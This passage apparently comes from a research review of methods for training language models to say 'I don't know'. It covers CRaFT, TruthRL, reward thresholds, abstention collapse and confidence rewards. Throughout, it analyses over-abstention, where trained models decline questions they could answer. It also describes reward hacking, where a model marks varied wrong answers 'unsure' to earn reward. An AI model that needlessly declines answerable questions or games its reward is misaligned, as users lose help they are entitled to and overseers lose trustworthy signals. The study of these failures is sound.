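Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite this result as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%. This understates the loss, because the 45.05% excludes every question that the original model got right only some of the time. When they tested the original model on the same questions, they measured an accuracy of 54.0%. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but it suggests that training lowered accuracy by about 25 points. About nine of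 those points were lost to the strict cut-off, and the other sixteen or so were lost because the trained model was more cautious than its labels required.

*Alignment for Honesty* gives evidence of the same overshoot at a much more lenient cut-off. Yang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.1, so a question got the "I don't know" label only if all ten sampled answers were wrong. They compared several forms of label on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 8,000 TriviaQA questions, half of which the model had answered correctly and half incorrectly.

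| Training target | Declined, of questions it failed before and after training | Declined, of questions it originally got right |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt invites abstention) | 33.8% | 12.5% |
| Plain answer or "I don't know" | 47.7% | 9.9% |
| Answer with confidence as a percentage | 61.1% | 12.4% |
| Answer with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% |
| Ten targets per question, one per sampled answer | 67.7% | 15.9% |

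With plain labels, the model still withheld 9.9% of the answers it used to get right, although it can have gotten few of those questions wrong ten times in a row. When Yang and colleagues raised the cut-off for plain labels, the model withheld more answers, both wrong and right. Cheng and colleagues found the same.

The confidence labels preserve information that a plain label discards. For a question the model answers correctly a few times out of ten, the target might be "I'm really not sure about this, but" followed by the correct answer. The model still learns to abstain where it knows nothing, and it also learns that its knowledge of other questions varies by degree. Compared with plain labels, confidence in words raised the rate of justified abstention by eleven points and lowered the rate of right answers by less than one additional point, the best trade-off in the table.

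The ten-target form conveys the degrees by repeating each question. If nine sampled answers are right and one is wrong, the training data contain the question nine times with an answer and once with "I don't know". A model trained on this should learn to decline with a probability of about 10%. But Yang and colleagues test the model by always taking its most probable next word, which may bias the result towards abstaining. The refusal always opens with the same words, whereas correct answers can open in several ways, which splits the probability between them. The model could then abstain on a question it gets right six times in ten. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but the explanation would fit the higher loss of right answers.

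### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues call this excessive declining "over-refusal" and trace it to two conflicts in the training data. The first, static conflict, arises when the model represents two questions in much the same way but their labels differ. Suppose a model knows almost nothing about two footballers and guesses that each was born in his country's capital. If only one guess is right, the model is trained to answer that question and decline the other, even though it knows equally little about both players.

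Zhu and colleagues looked for such conflicts by comparing the model's hidden states (the internal numbers from which it computes its reply) across questions. In a two-dimensional plot of these states, the questions labelled known and unknown overlapped heavily. They also found, across models and datasets, many questions labelled unknown that had a very close neighbour labelled known, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. When they selected training questions by the model's certainty as well as its correctness, the overlap shrank considerably. Some of that reduction is built in, because the selection discards confident errors and hesitant right answers.

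In their appendix, they attribute the conflict to sudden jumps in the probability of the right answer as the hidden state changes. This can't be correct, because the formula that converts hidden states into probabilities is continuous, as the appendix's own derivatives show. A simpler explanation, illustrated by the footballer example, is that two nearly identical states lead to the same kind of guess, and whether the guess is right depends on a fact outside the model.

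*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) provides separate evidence that a model's internal states can look similar when it makes an error and when it knows the answer. Some of the errors it studies draw on associations the model has learned about the subject, while others have no such basis. The researchers trained models to decline 1,000 questions that led to one type of error while still answering 1,000 questions they knew. Models trained on the baseless errors also declined new questions of that type, but they declined only 28% of the questions that led to association-based errors. Training directly on association-based errors raised this only to 33%. The paper explains that the hidden states behind these errors vary too much from subject to subject for the model to learn a common pattern.

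Conflicting labels alone don't explain why the model declines too much rather than too little. If half of a group of indistinguishable questions carried each label, the model would be as likely to err in either direction. The mix of training examples can make it decline more often, and Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every answered one in all their abstention training. Llama 3 8B Instruct was right less than half the time on 42,457 of the 87,622 TriviaQA training questions, or 48%. If the cut-off was one half, the training set raised the share of unknown questions from 48% to 80%. The odds that a question was known fell from about 1.06 to 1 down to 0.25 to 1, a factor of more than four. A model that learned these proportions would answer only when the original odds that it knew the answer exceeded about 4.3 to 1, a probability of 81%. The ratio of examples can therefore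 act as a second, hidden cut-off, and Zhu and colleagues don't vary it.

### Labels that go out of date

The second cause, dynamic conflict, arises because the model changes during training while the labels still reflect what the original model could answer. Fine-tuning may make some questions labelled "I don't know" answerable, for instance by helping the model recall a fact it had already stored. Further training then teaches the model to decline questions it can now answer.

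Zhu and colleagues tested this with "rehearsal training". They fine-tuned Llama 3 on questions it already answered correctly with high certainty, which should teach it no new facts, and then measured its correctness on all the questions again. Correctness improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had started below one half, but on only 12% to 23% of those in TriviaQA, depending on the amount of rehearsal.

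The 69% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. For MMLU, the paper measures correctness as the probability the model assigns to the right letter and counts any increase, so a rise from 10% to 11% qualifies even though the question still counts as unknown. The paper's counts show that this probability rose for only 13% of the questions that started at 50% or above. Rehearsal could have produced the same pattern by making the model less confident in all its answers, which tends to raise low probabilities and lower high ones.

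R-Tuning's results show more clearly how far fine-tuning can shift the boundary. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 37.8% to 63.7% on new ParaRel questions from familiar domains. Much of this gain may come from learning the expected form of answer, since the original model had no instruction training. Whatever the cause, about a quarter of the questions became answerable, and labels from the original model would have marked them as unknown. The replacement version of R-Tuning, with its out-of-date labels, answered 37.9% of all the questions correctly, losing nearly all of the improvement from ordinary training.

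In a related experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on labels made for Baichuan2, a different model of similar size. The share of right answers fell to 8.85%, and the model declined about four-fifths of the questions it knew. Baichuan2's labels also contained more "I don't know" targets, so the mismatch between labels and model is not the only possible cause.

### CRaFT's repair

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to remove both conflicts from the training data before fine-tuning. In the first stage, they measured the original model's correctness and certainty on every training question. For open questions, correctness was the share of ten sampled answers that were right, and certainty was how similar the ten answers were in meaning. They measured correctness again after rehearsal training to see which questions the model had improved on.

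The second stage selects the training examples. Questions above the correctness cut-off are candidates for keeping their answers, and those below it are candidates for "I don't know". The method drops any question below the cut-off whose correctness rose in rehearsal, because the model may learn the answer during training. It then keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest, and fine-tunes the original model, not the rehearsed one, on them.

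The paper's algorithm excludes questions whose correctness improved or stayed the same, but a figure caption excludes only those that improved. Taken literally, the algorithm's rule would exclude every open question with no right answers out of ten, because its score can't fall. Those questions are the clearest cases of ignorance, so the caption's rule makes more sense.

The experiments compare CRaFT with the standard recipe, which selects by correctness alone. The researchers trained models on MMLU or TriviaQA and also tested each one on a less familiar dataset, either ARC-Challenge (science exam questions) or Natural Questions (search queries). Each cell shows the percentages of all questions that the model answered right and wrong.

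| Model and test | Original | Standard recipe | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 53.9 / 46.0 | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
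| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, CRaFT gives fewer right answers and abstains more often than the method it is meant to fix, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that it alleviates over-refusal. On MMLU with Llama 3, the abstention rate rises from 14.5% to 37.1%. CRaFT's gains come mostly from fewer wrong answers.

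CRaFT nevertheless wins every comparison on the paper's "truthful helpfulness score", which is the share of right answers minus L times the share of wrong ones. The paper sets L to the original model's ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so for Llama 3 on MMLU or TriviaQA, one error cancels about two right answers. With that weighting, CRaFT clearly beats the standard recipe on MMLU, scoring 34.0 against 20.4. If errors and right answers count equally (L = 1), its lead shrinks to 43.7 against 42.3. On TriviaQA at L = 1, the original Llama 3 scores 33.6, the standard recipe 32.2 and CRaFT 32.6, so both forms of training removed more right answers than wrong ones.

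The paper never counts over-abstentions, but its totals imply a minimum. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 went from 66.8% right answers to 43.5% after CRaFT, a net loss of 23.3 points. The trained model answered only 10.9% of questions wrongly, so wrong answers can account for at most 10.9 points of that loss. At least 12.4% of all questions must therefore have gone from a right answer to an abstention, which is almost a fifth of those the model originally got right. The true figure could be much higher. The same calculation gives a minimum of 8.2% for the standard recipe, so these results don't establish that CRaFT reduced over-abstention.

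Zhu and colleagues also tested the parts of CRaFT separately. On TriviaQA, selecting by correctness and certainty without the rehearsal filter recovered some right answers. Llama 3 answered 49.1% of questions correctly, against 45.4% with the standard recipe, although its wrong answers also rose from 13.2% to 18.0%. Adding the rehearsal filter lowered the share of right answers in six of the eight comparisons. It should have raised that share if questions becoming known during training were a major cause of over-abstention. The filter may still pick better examples of ignorance, but the theory predicts a different benefit.

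### Changing the mix, the training method or the order

A developer can also adjust how many abstention examples the training data contain. Yang and colleagues balanced known and unknown questions so that the model would decline neither too often nor too rarely, but it still declined somewhat too often. Small additions to the data can have a large effect. Their ten-target model, trained only on TriviaQA, rarely declined MMLU questions and withheld 4.15% of the answers it had previously gotten right there. After they added 284 MMLU questions to the original 8,000, it withheld 44.61%, and its accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%. With the same addition, the share withheld by the version that states its confidence in words rose only from 1.03% to 5.30%. Some of the difference probably comes from the ten-target form, which turns 284 questions into 2,840 examples.

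Preference training instead teaches the model to prefer a correct answer to an unnecessary abstention. Cheng and colleagues first trained a model on half of the Idk dataset with the standard method. They then sampled its replies to the other half, used the Idk labels to pair better replies with worse ones, and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization.

| Share of all questions | Supervised only | Supervised, then preference |
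|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: right answers | 28.57% | 39.30% |
| TriviaQA: unknown and declined | 46.19% | 38.59% |
| Natural Questions: right answers | 15.93% | 20.91% |
| Natural Questions: unknown and declined | 53.99% | 45.60% |

On TriviaQA, preference training recovered 10.7 points of right answers, a larger gain than any version of CRaFT made over its own baseline. The model also attempted 7.6 points more of the questions labelled unknown, and some of those attempts were probably right. At L = 1 this is a net improvement. On Natural Questions, which the training data did not include, the model gained 5.0 points of right answers but attempted 8.4 points more of the unknown questions. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to preference training encouraging the model to answer more. This suggests that the method works partly by lowering the model's threshold for answering rather than by improving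 its judgement of what it knows, although the improvement on TriviaQA seems too large to come from a change of threshold alone.

Larger models also wrongly decline fewer questions. With supervised training only, questions that the model declined despite a "known" label made up 19.24% of all questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 10.78% for the 70-billion one, even though the larger model could answer more questions and so had more it could wrongly decline. To get that result, Cheng and colleagues had to give up the usual practice of keeping the version with the lowest error on held-out data, because for the 70-billion model that version tended to decline many questions it could answer.

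The order of training can also matter when a developer teaches both abstention and safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tested both orders. Models that learned safety refusals first lost a substantial part of their factual accuracy and general ability, while those that learned abstention first kept both and still declined harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge.

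## How rewards for abstaining set the answer rate

Reinforcement learning scores the model's current replies, so it doesn't need fixed "I don't know" labels, which go out of date in supervised training. The reward for abstaining implies how confident the model should be before it answers. Training doesn't always get the model to answer at that level of confidence, and sometimes it makes the model stop answering altogether.

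### Scoring several replies to one question

Most work on rewarded abstention uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. With a ternary reward, one training step goes like this:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question, often eight.
2. A grader gives each reply a reward: +1 if it is correct, *a* if it is an abstention and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the reply's advantage.
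4. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. A further penalty, called the KL penalty, usually discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

Suppose *a* is 0 and the eight replies are two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, for an average reward of −0.125. The advantages are about +1.44 for a right answer, +0.16 for an abstention and −1.12 for a wrong answer, so the model becomes slightly more inclined to abstain on this question. With three right answers and two wrong ones, the average would be +0.125, and each abstention would have an advantage of about −0.16.

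A binary reward gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. An abstention therefore never scores above its group's average, and it scores below the average whenever another reply in the group is right, so training removes abstentions.

### The threshold the reward implies

If an attempted answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected reward is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Answering pays when this exceeds *a*, which means when

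*p* > (1 + *a*)/2.

This is the break-even threshold on a different scale. Subtracting *a* from all three rewards and dividing the results by 1 − *a* gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, and −L for a wrong answer, where L = (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*).

| Abstention reward *a* | Threshold | Equivalent penalty L |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 1/3 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 3 |

The group comparison applies the same rule to each question. If a share *p* of the attempted answers in a group is right, those attempts have an average reward of 2*p* − 1. The group's overall average lies between 2*p* − 1 and the abstention reward *a*, so an abstention scores above the group's average exactly when *a* is greater than 2*p* − 1. A fixed abstention reward therefore already encourages abstaining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones.

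The threshold applies to the model's success rate during training, which the grader can measure. On a new question, the model has to estimate its chance of answering correctly from the question alone, and the reward doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with *a* = 0 to train two small open models on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the average percentages of all questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered right and wrong.

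| | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 / 53.1 | 37.7 / 54.1 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 | 40.1 / 48.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 36.7 / 63.3 | 52.2 / 47.7 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

Compared with the original model, TruthRL seems to lose very few right answers. It gives about one point fewer without documents and nearly seven points more with them. The binary-reward model is a stricter baseline because it shows how many questions a model trained in the same way can get right if it never abstains. Compared with that model, TruthRL gives 5.7 points fewer right answers without documents and 7.8 points fewer with them, but it also gives 42.8 and 28.9 points fewer wrong answers. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

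TruthRL also caused less over-abstention than supervised training did. The R-Tuning model in this comparison was trained to say "I don't know" only to questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, yet its share of right answers without documents fell by 12 percentage points. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems outside the training domain, it declined 91.3% of the questions. The TruthRL model declined 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than the original model.

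Wei and colleagues conclude that TruthRL abstains only when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Part of their evidence is a set of hard CRAG questions, of which the model declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong. But they chose questions that almost no method could answer, so abstaining could lose very few correct answers. The test shows that TruthRL can recognize very hard questions, but the test can't detect over-abstention.

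They also retrained the model with two other abstention rewards and tested it on CRAG with documents.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 increased abstentions by 8.6 points and reduced right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again to 0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 points and reduced right answers by 6.1 points. As a rough estimate, about 63% of the answers lost in the second step would have been right, which fits a threshold moving from 50% to 75%. The figure for the first step is 13%, below the expected range of 25% to 50%. Each row is a separate training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

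The paper recommends a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the best score for right answers minus wrong ones. That score sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 1, which is also the penalty that a reward of 0 implies. At L = 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does best. But a reward of 0 still beats −0.5 at L = 1/3, which is some evidence for it that doesn't depend on choosing L = 1.

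A more elaborate version gave +1 for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. It did slightly worse than the plain reward. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the fixed labels, which went out of date during training.

### One model for each error penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) keep the abstention reward at 0 and instead vary L, the penalty for an error, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained copies of Qwen3 1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. The copies differed mainly in L, which was 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20, giving confidence thresholds for answering from 0% to 95%.

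The model trained without a penalty got about 84% of the test puzzles right and almost never abstained. With a penalty of L = 1, the model got 77.5% right and declined 19.5%, and 95% of the answers it gave were right. At L = 10, more than 99% of the answers given were right. The models abstained mostly on puzzles the researchers had classed as hard. Those trained with penalties up to 10 ended up declining roughly 5% to 15% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones.

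The model trained at L = 20, a severe penalty, declined every puzzle. When the researchers scored all the models at L = 20, it earned nothing, while the one trained at L = 10 earned 0.56 points per puzzle. Training at L = 20 had therefore failed to produce a much better policy that the same base model could learn.

Even the L = 10 model came close to declining every puzzle. Around step 80 of training, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it declined only 10% of them but still declined nearly all the hard ones.

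The trade-off was less favourable on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with the larger Qwen3.5 4B. Going from no penalty to L = 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% of all problems and lowered right answers by about one percentage point. Raising L to 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but it also raised abstention to 34% and lowered right answers by another 25 points. That is about seven right answers lost for each further error avoided, so the increase is worthwhile only if L is above seven. Mohamadi and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by its score on the same problems they report, which probably inflates the results a little.

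Mohamadi and colleagues also compared these models with an external threshold. They trained a model to answer every problem and state its confidence, then withheld answers whose confidence fell below L/(1 + L). Reinforced Hesitation matched this method when errors carried no penalty and scored higher at the other penalties, especially the large ones. This is evidence against thresholds on stated confidence, but it doesn't test other confidence estimators. Reinforced Hesitation also requires training a separate model for each penalty, because a single model with the penalty written in its prompt adapted only weakly. When one of these separate models declines a question, Mohamadi and colleagues pass it to a less cautious one.

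### When average accuracy falls below the threshold

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with GRPO and varied the reward for abstaining on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions to which they added an "I don't know" option. The cells show the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined.

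| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of up to ten points may be due to chance, but the difference between 7% and 78% abstention is too large for that. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right. Its abstention rate jumped when the threshold rose past that accuracy, from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen started at 67.5% accuracy, above every threshold in the table, and kept answering throughout.

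When average accuracy is below the threshold, a model that answers everything earns less than one that answers nothing. The best policy is still to answer the questions it is likely to get right, but simply answering less often also raises the reward and is easier to learn. Models below the threshold don't always end up abstaining on most questions, though. Jha and colleagues also gave Granite supervised training on R-Tuning labels before reinforcement learning. With an abstention reward of 0, that version declined only 7% of the medical questions, although just under half of all its replies were right.

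The opposite failure, in which the model doesn't learn to abstain, occurs when it hardly ever abstains before training. Granite declined 0.03% of open mathematics questions when the prompt allowed it to, and none after reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. Jha and colleagues explain that training cannot reinforce a reply that almost never appears among the samples. After supervised training on data with 30% random "I don't know" labels, reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 led the model to decline 39% of the questions. It got 35% right, compared with about 50% originally.

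### Why the lost answers don't come back

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model that has nearly stopped answering may not recover. Under the rewards +1, 0 and −L, every abstention earns zero. If all eight replies to a question are abstentions, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. A model with a 1% chance of answering abstains in all eight replies 92% of the time.

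The argument can be made exact. Let *s* be the probability that the model answers, and let *m* = (1 + L)*p* − L be the expected reward for an answer. The expected reward for the question is then *s* × *m*. Training doesn't change *s* directly. It changes an internal score *v* that determines *s* through the logistic function, *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). The push that the reward exerts on *v* is

*s*(1 − *s*) × *m*.

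When *s* is close to zero, so is the push, however profitable the answer would be.

The KL penalty ought to prevent this by pulling the model back towards its starting point. But its pull on *v* is proportional to

*s*(1 − *s*) × (*v*₀ − *v*),

where *v*₀ is the starting score. Suppose a model began by answering 88% of the time. At an answer rate of 50%, the last two factors multiply to about 0.5. At an answer rate of 0.1%, the model has drifted much further, but the product is only about 0.009. The penalty pulls more than fifty times less hard, just when the model needs it most.

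Training on hard questions can make a model stop answering easy ones if it uses a shared signal to decide whether to answer. Suppose L = 4.5, which gives a threshold of 82%, and the model would get half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so the model should answer only the easy half. But if it becomes less willing to answer in general, it avoids far more loss on the hard questions than it gives up on the easy ones. The training signal may fade before the model learns to separate the two.

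Meanwhile, the average training reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model abstains more often, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

### Assumptions and measured runs

In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, the collapse occurs only if three conditions hold: answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited signal for deciding whether to answer, and the model can choose to abstain during training. If training could adjust the answer probability separately for each question, for example, then with a weak KL penalty the model would learn the correct decision about whether to answer for nearly every question.

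The first condition isn't unusual. Che and colleagues cite a factual benchmark on which at least 33 of more than 36 frontier models scored below zero with L = 1. Still, a developer could avoid this condition by including enough easy questions in the training set.

The proofs don't cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and what to write. Che and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using a mix of trivia questions on which answering everything would lose points. They restricted the first word of each reply to two choices, one that began an answer and one that declined, so that they could directly read the probability of answering.

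The researchers followed 500 held-out questions that the 1.5-billion model answered well. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so nearly all of those abstentions were over-abstentions. In a control run that ignored the rewards on hard questions but was otherwise identical, the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that the rewards on hard questions caused the model to stop answering easy ones.

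By the end of training, the reward's push on the silent model measured zero, and the KL penalty's push was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The 7-billion model also collapsed within ten steps, but it began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. This single run suggests that the collapse can end by itself. Few developers would wait that long, since Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle training lasted 312 steps and Jha and colleagues' at most 500.

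These experiments deliberately created the conditions for a collapse, using one family of models and an artificial first word. They show that the mechanism can operate in a real language model. No one has yet tested how often it does so in ordinary training, where a model declines in its own words.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. If a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is +√7 when it is right and −√7 when it is wrong, whatever the value of L. A penalty of 4.5 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the threshold drops from 82% to 50%. As a result, training encourages a model that almost always abstains to give answers that the intended reward would discourage. Leaving out the division, as Mohamadi and colleagues did, avoids this distortion but doesn't prevent a collapse.

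### Taking abstention out of training

Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence. Once the system is in use, the operator withholds low-confidence answers, which is a form of selective answering.

The confidence report earns 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *c* is the reported confidence and *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, this score is highest when the reported confidence equals the real chance of being right. Used alone, however, it would reward bad answers. A model with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.76 on average by reporting 40%, but it would earn 1 by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and reporting 0%. The repair therefore adds a reward for correctness, which has to be worth more than 1 point for better answers to earn more on average at every level of accuracy.

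With a correctness reward of 2, the smaller model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run of the larger model ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The researchers used a simple trained classifier to read the model's confidence from its hidden states, so the results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

### Making the reward depend on the samples

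Other researchers have tried to keep models answering by adjusting the advantage for abstaining according to the group's replies. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from TruthRL's advantages and adds 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of each abstention, where *p* is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. In the first example above, two of five attempts were right, so the abstention's advantage rises by 0.2, from 0.16 to 0.36.

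The TIAR paper argues that TruthRL's fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult. The reward does, but the advantage of abstaining already depends on difficulty. It is positive when *p*, the model's chance of answering correctly, is below one half and negative when *p* is above. TIAR's adjustment always has the same sign as this advantage, so it strengthens the existing incentive to abstain or answer and leaves the threshold at 50%.

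The measured gains are small. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR had a better abstention score than TruthRL on 17 of 31 test sets and better accuracy on 11 of 24. Many of those sets contain questions with false premises or missing details, which call for a different kind of abstention. Applying the adjustment at 0.3 strength gave clearly worse results than applying it at full strength or not at all. Each result comes from one training run, and this odd pattern suggests chance differences between runs may be as large as the method's effect.

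Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a larger change in *UCPO*, after first showing how badly a fixed abstention reward can fail. On their scale, a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one 1, so the abstention reward equals the confidence threshold for answering. Llama 3.1 8B originally solved about 19% of their mathematics test problems. With abstention rewards of 0.5 and above, its abstention rate rose to 100% during training.

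UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other. It then sets an abstention's advantage to a right answer's advantage multiplied by

*P*_w(1 − *P*_u)/(*P*_u + *P*_w) − *P*_r*P*_u/(*P*_r + *P*_w),

where *P*_r, *P*_w and *P*_u are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. The first term rewards abstaining when wrong answers are common. The second grows with the number of abstentions and acts as a brake.

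This formula no longer has a fixed threshold. Setting it to zero shows where training should settle if the groups are large. If the model's attempts at a question are right 90% of the time, it would abstain on about 22% of its tries. It would abstain on 44% if its attempts are right half the time, and on 72% if they are right 10% of the time. The method keeps the model from always abstaining, but it also seems to build in some over-abstention on questions the model knows well.

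On mathematics, UCPO raised Llama's attempted-answer accuracy from 19.1% to 28.5% and its F1 score, which penalizes abstaining, from 19.1 to 22.7. The fixed rewards lowered the F1 score to between 4 and 13. On the general-knowledge tests, much of UCPO's improvement in reliability came from answering fewer questions. It had the highest attempted-answer accuracy with both models, but also the lowest F1 score of all the methods, including the untrained model.

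*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* trains the model to always answer and then add "sure" or "unsure". The researchers count "unsure" as an abstention. During training, they sample ten replies to each question and group those with the same meaning. If six replies name Wout Weghorst and the other four each name a different player, the six earn a reward for saying "sure" and the four for saying "unsure". The threshold is five matching replies out of ten. Correct answers earn a separate reward.

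Before training on ParaRel, Llama 3 8B answered 68.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly. After training, it answered 61.7% correctly and marked those answers "sure", a drop of 6.7 points. With R-Tuning, the share was only 26.3%. On Natural Questions, the 6.7-point drop grew to 15.4 points, from 37.1% to 21.7%. On ParaRel itself, the share of correct answers rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, although R-Tuning had a better combined F1 there.

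When the researchers removed the reward for correct answers, the model marked almost everything "unsure". It could earn the confidence reward by giving varied wrong answers and labeling each one "unsure". Without its correctness reward, Che and colleagues' confidence score could be exploited in the same way.

TIAR still lets the model abstain during training, and its adjustment needs at least one attempted answer in the group, so it would have no effect once a model had collapsed into always abstaining. Neither TIAR nor TruthRL led to such a collapse. Che and colleagues attribute this to the training questions, because answering all of them with retrieved documents may not have lost points. TruthRL's results with documents fit this explanation, since the binary-reward Llama got 60.3% of CRAG questions right. Without documents, the binary-reward model got only 42.8% right, yet the TruthRL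 model still answered 55% of the questions. If the TruthRL model was also trained without documents, then losing points on average was not enough to make it abstain on every question.

UCPO's limit on abstention may keep a model from reaching the point where it abstains on nearly every question, and the proofs don't cover how UCPO computes advantages. If a model did reach that point, recovery could be harder than with ordinary GRPO, because UCPO discards any group of responses that doesn't include both a right and a wrong answer. At an answer rate of 1%, fewer than three in every thousand groups of eight responses contain the two or more answers this requires.

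The semantic confidence reward is the least exposed to this problem. It grades every sampled answer, so the model still gets a training signal for correctness even if it marks everything "unsure". The model could still get stuck on one label, though, because when all ten replies have the same label, there is no way to compare "sure" with "unsure".

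## What happens to the remaining answers and to other abilities

Training a model to say "I don't know" can change it in three ways. It answers fewer questions. It may change the answers it still gives, for instance by getting a question wrong that it used to get right. It may also get better or worse at unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic or summarizing. A score that counts abstentions as wrong can fall for any of these reasons.

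All the results on abstention training in this section come from open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### Fewer answers or worse ones

*DeclineCraft* tests models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. In the main test, the model also gets five passages from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. That version of the wiki contains the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about things added to the wiki later, so the model should decline to answer them.

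To build the unanswerable questions, the researchers had a language model read three random passages from the old wiki and write a short scene, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. A search then found related passages in pages created after the cut-off. From these, the language model picked a fact that the closest old passages didn't contain and wrote a question about it, in this case how many armor points copper horse armor provides. A second language model rejected the question if the old wiki already answered it. The researchers also read every unanswerable question and replaced 21 malformed ones. They made the answerable questions from old pages through a similar process, so the two kinds are worded similarly. A simple classifier that saw the wording without the item names separated them only slightly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.57).

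Copper horse armor provides four armor points, but the old wiki covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without passages, invented a value of eight. Qwen3 32B said no such item existed and answered zero. In the benchmark, Qwen's reply is classed as a premise denial, and only Gemma's counts as a correct abstention. The scene makes abstaining harder because it leads the search to passages that look relevant. When the researchers removed it, the average rate of correct abstention across ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

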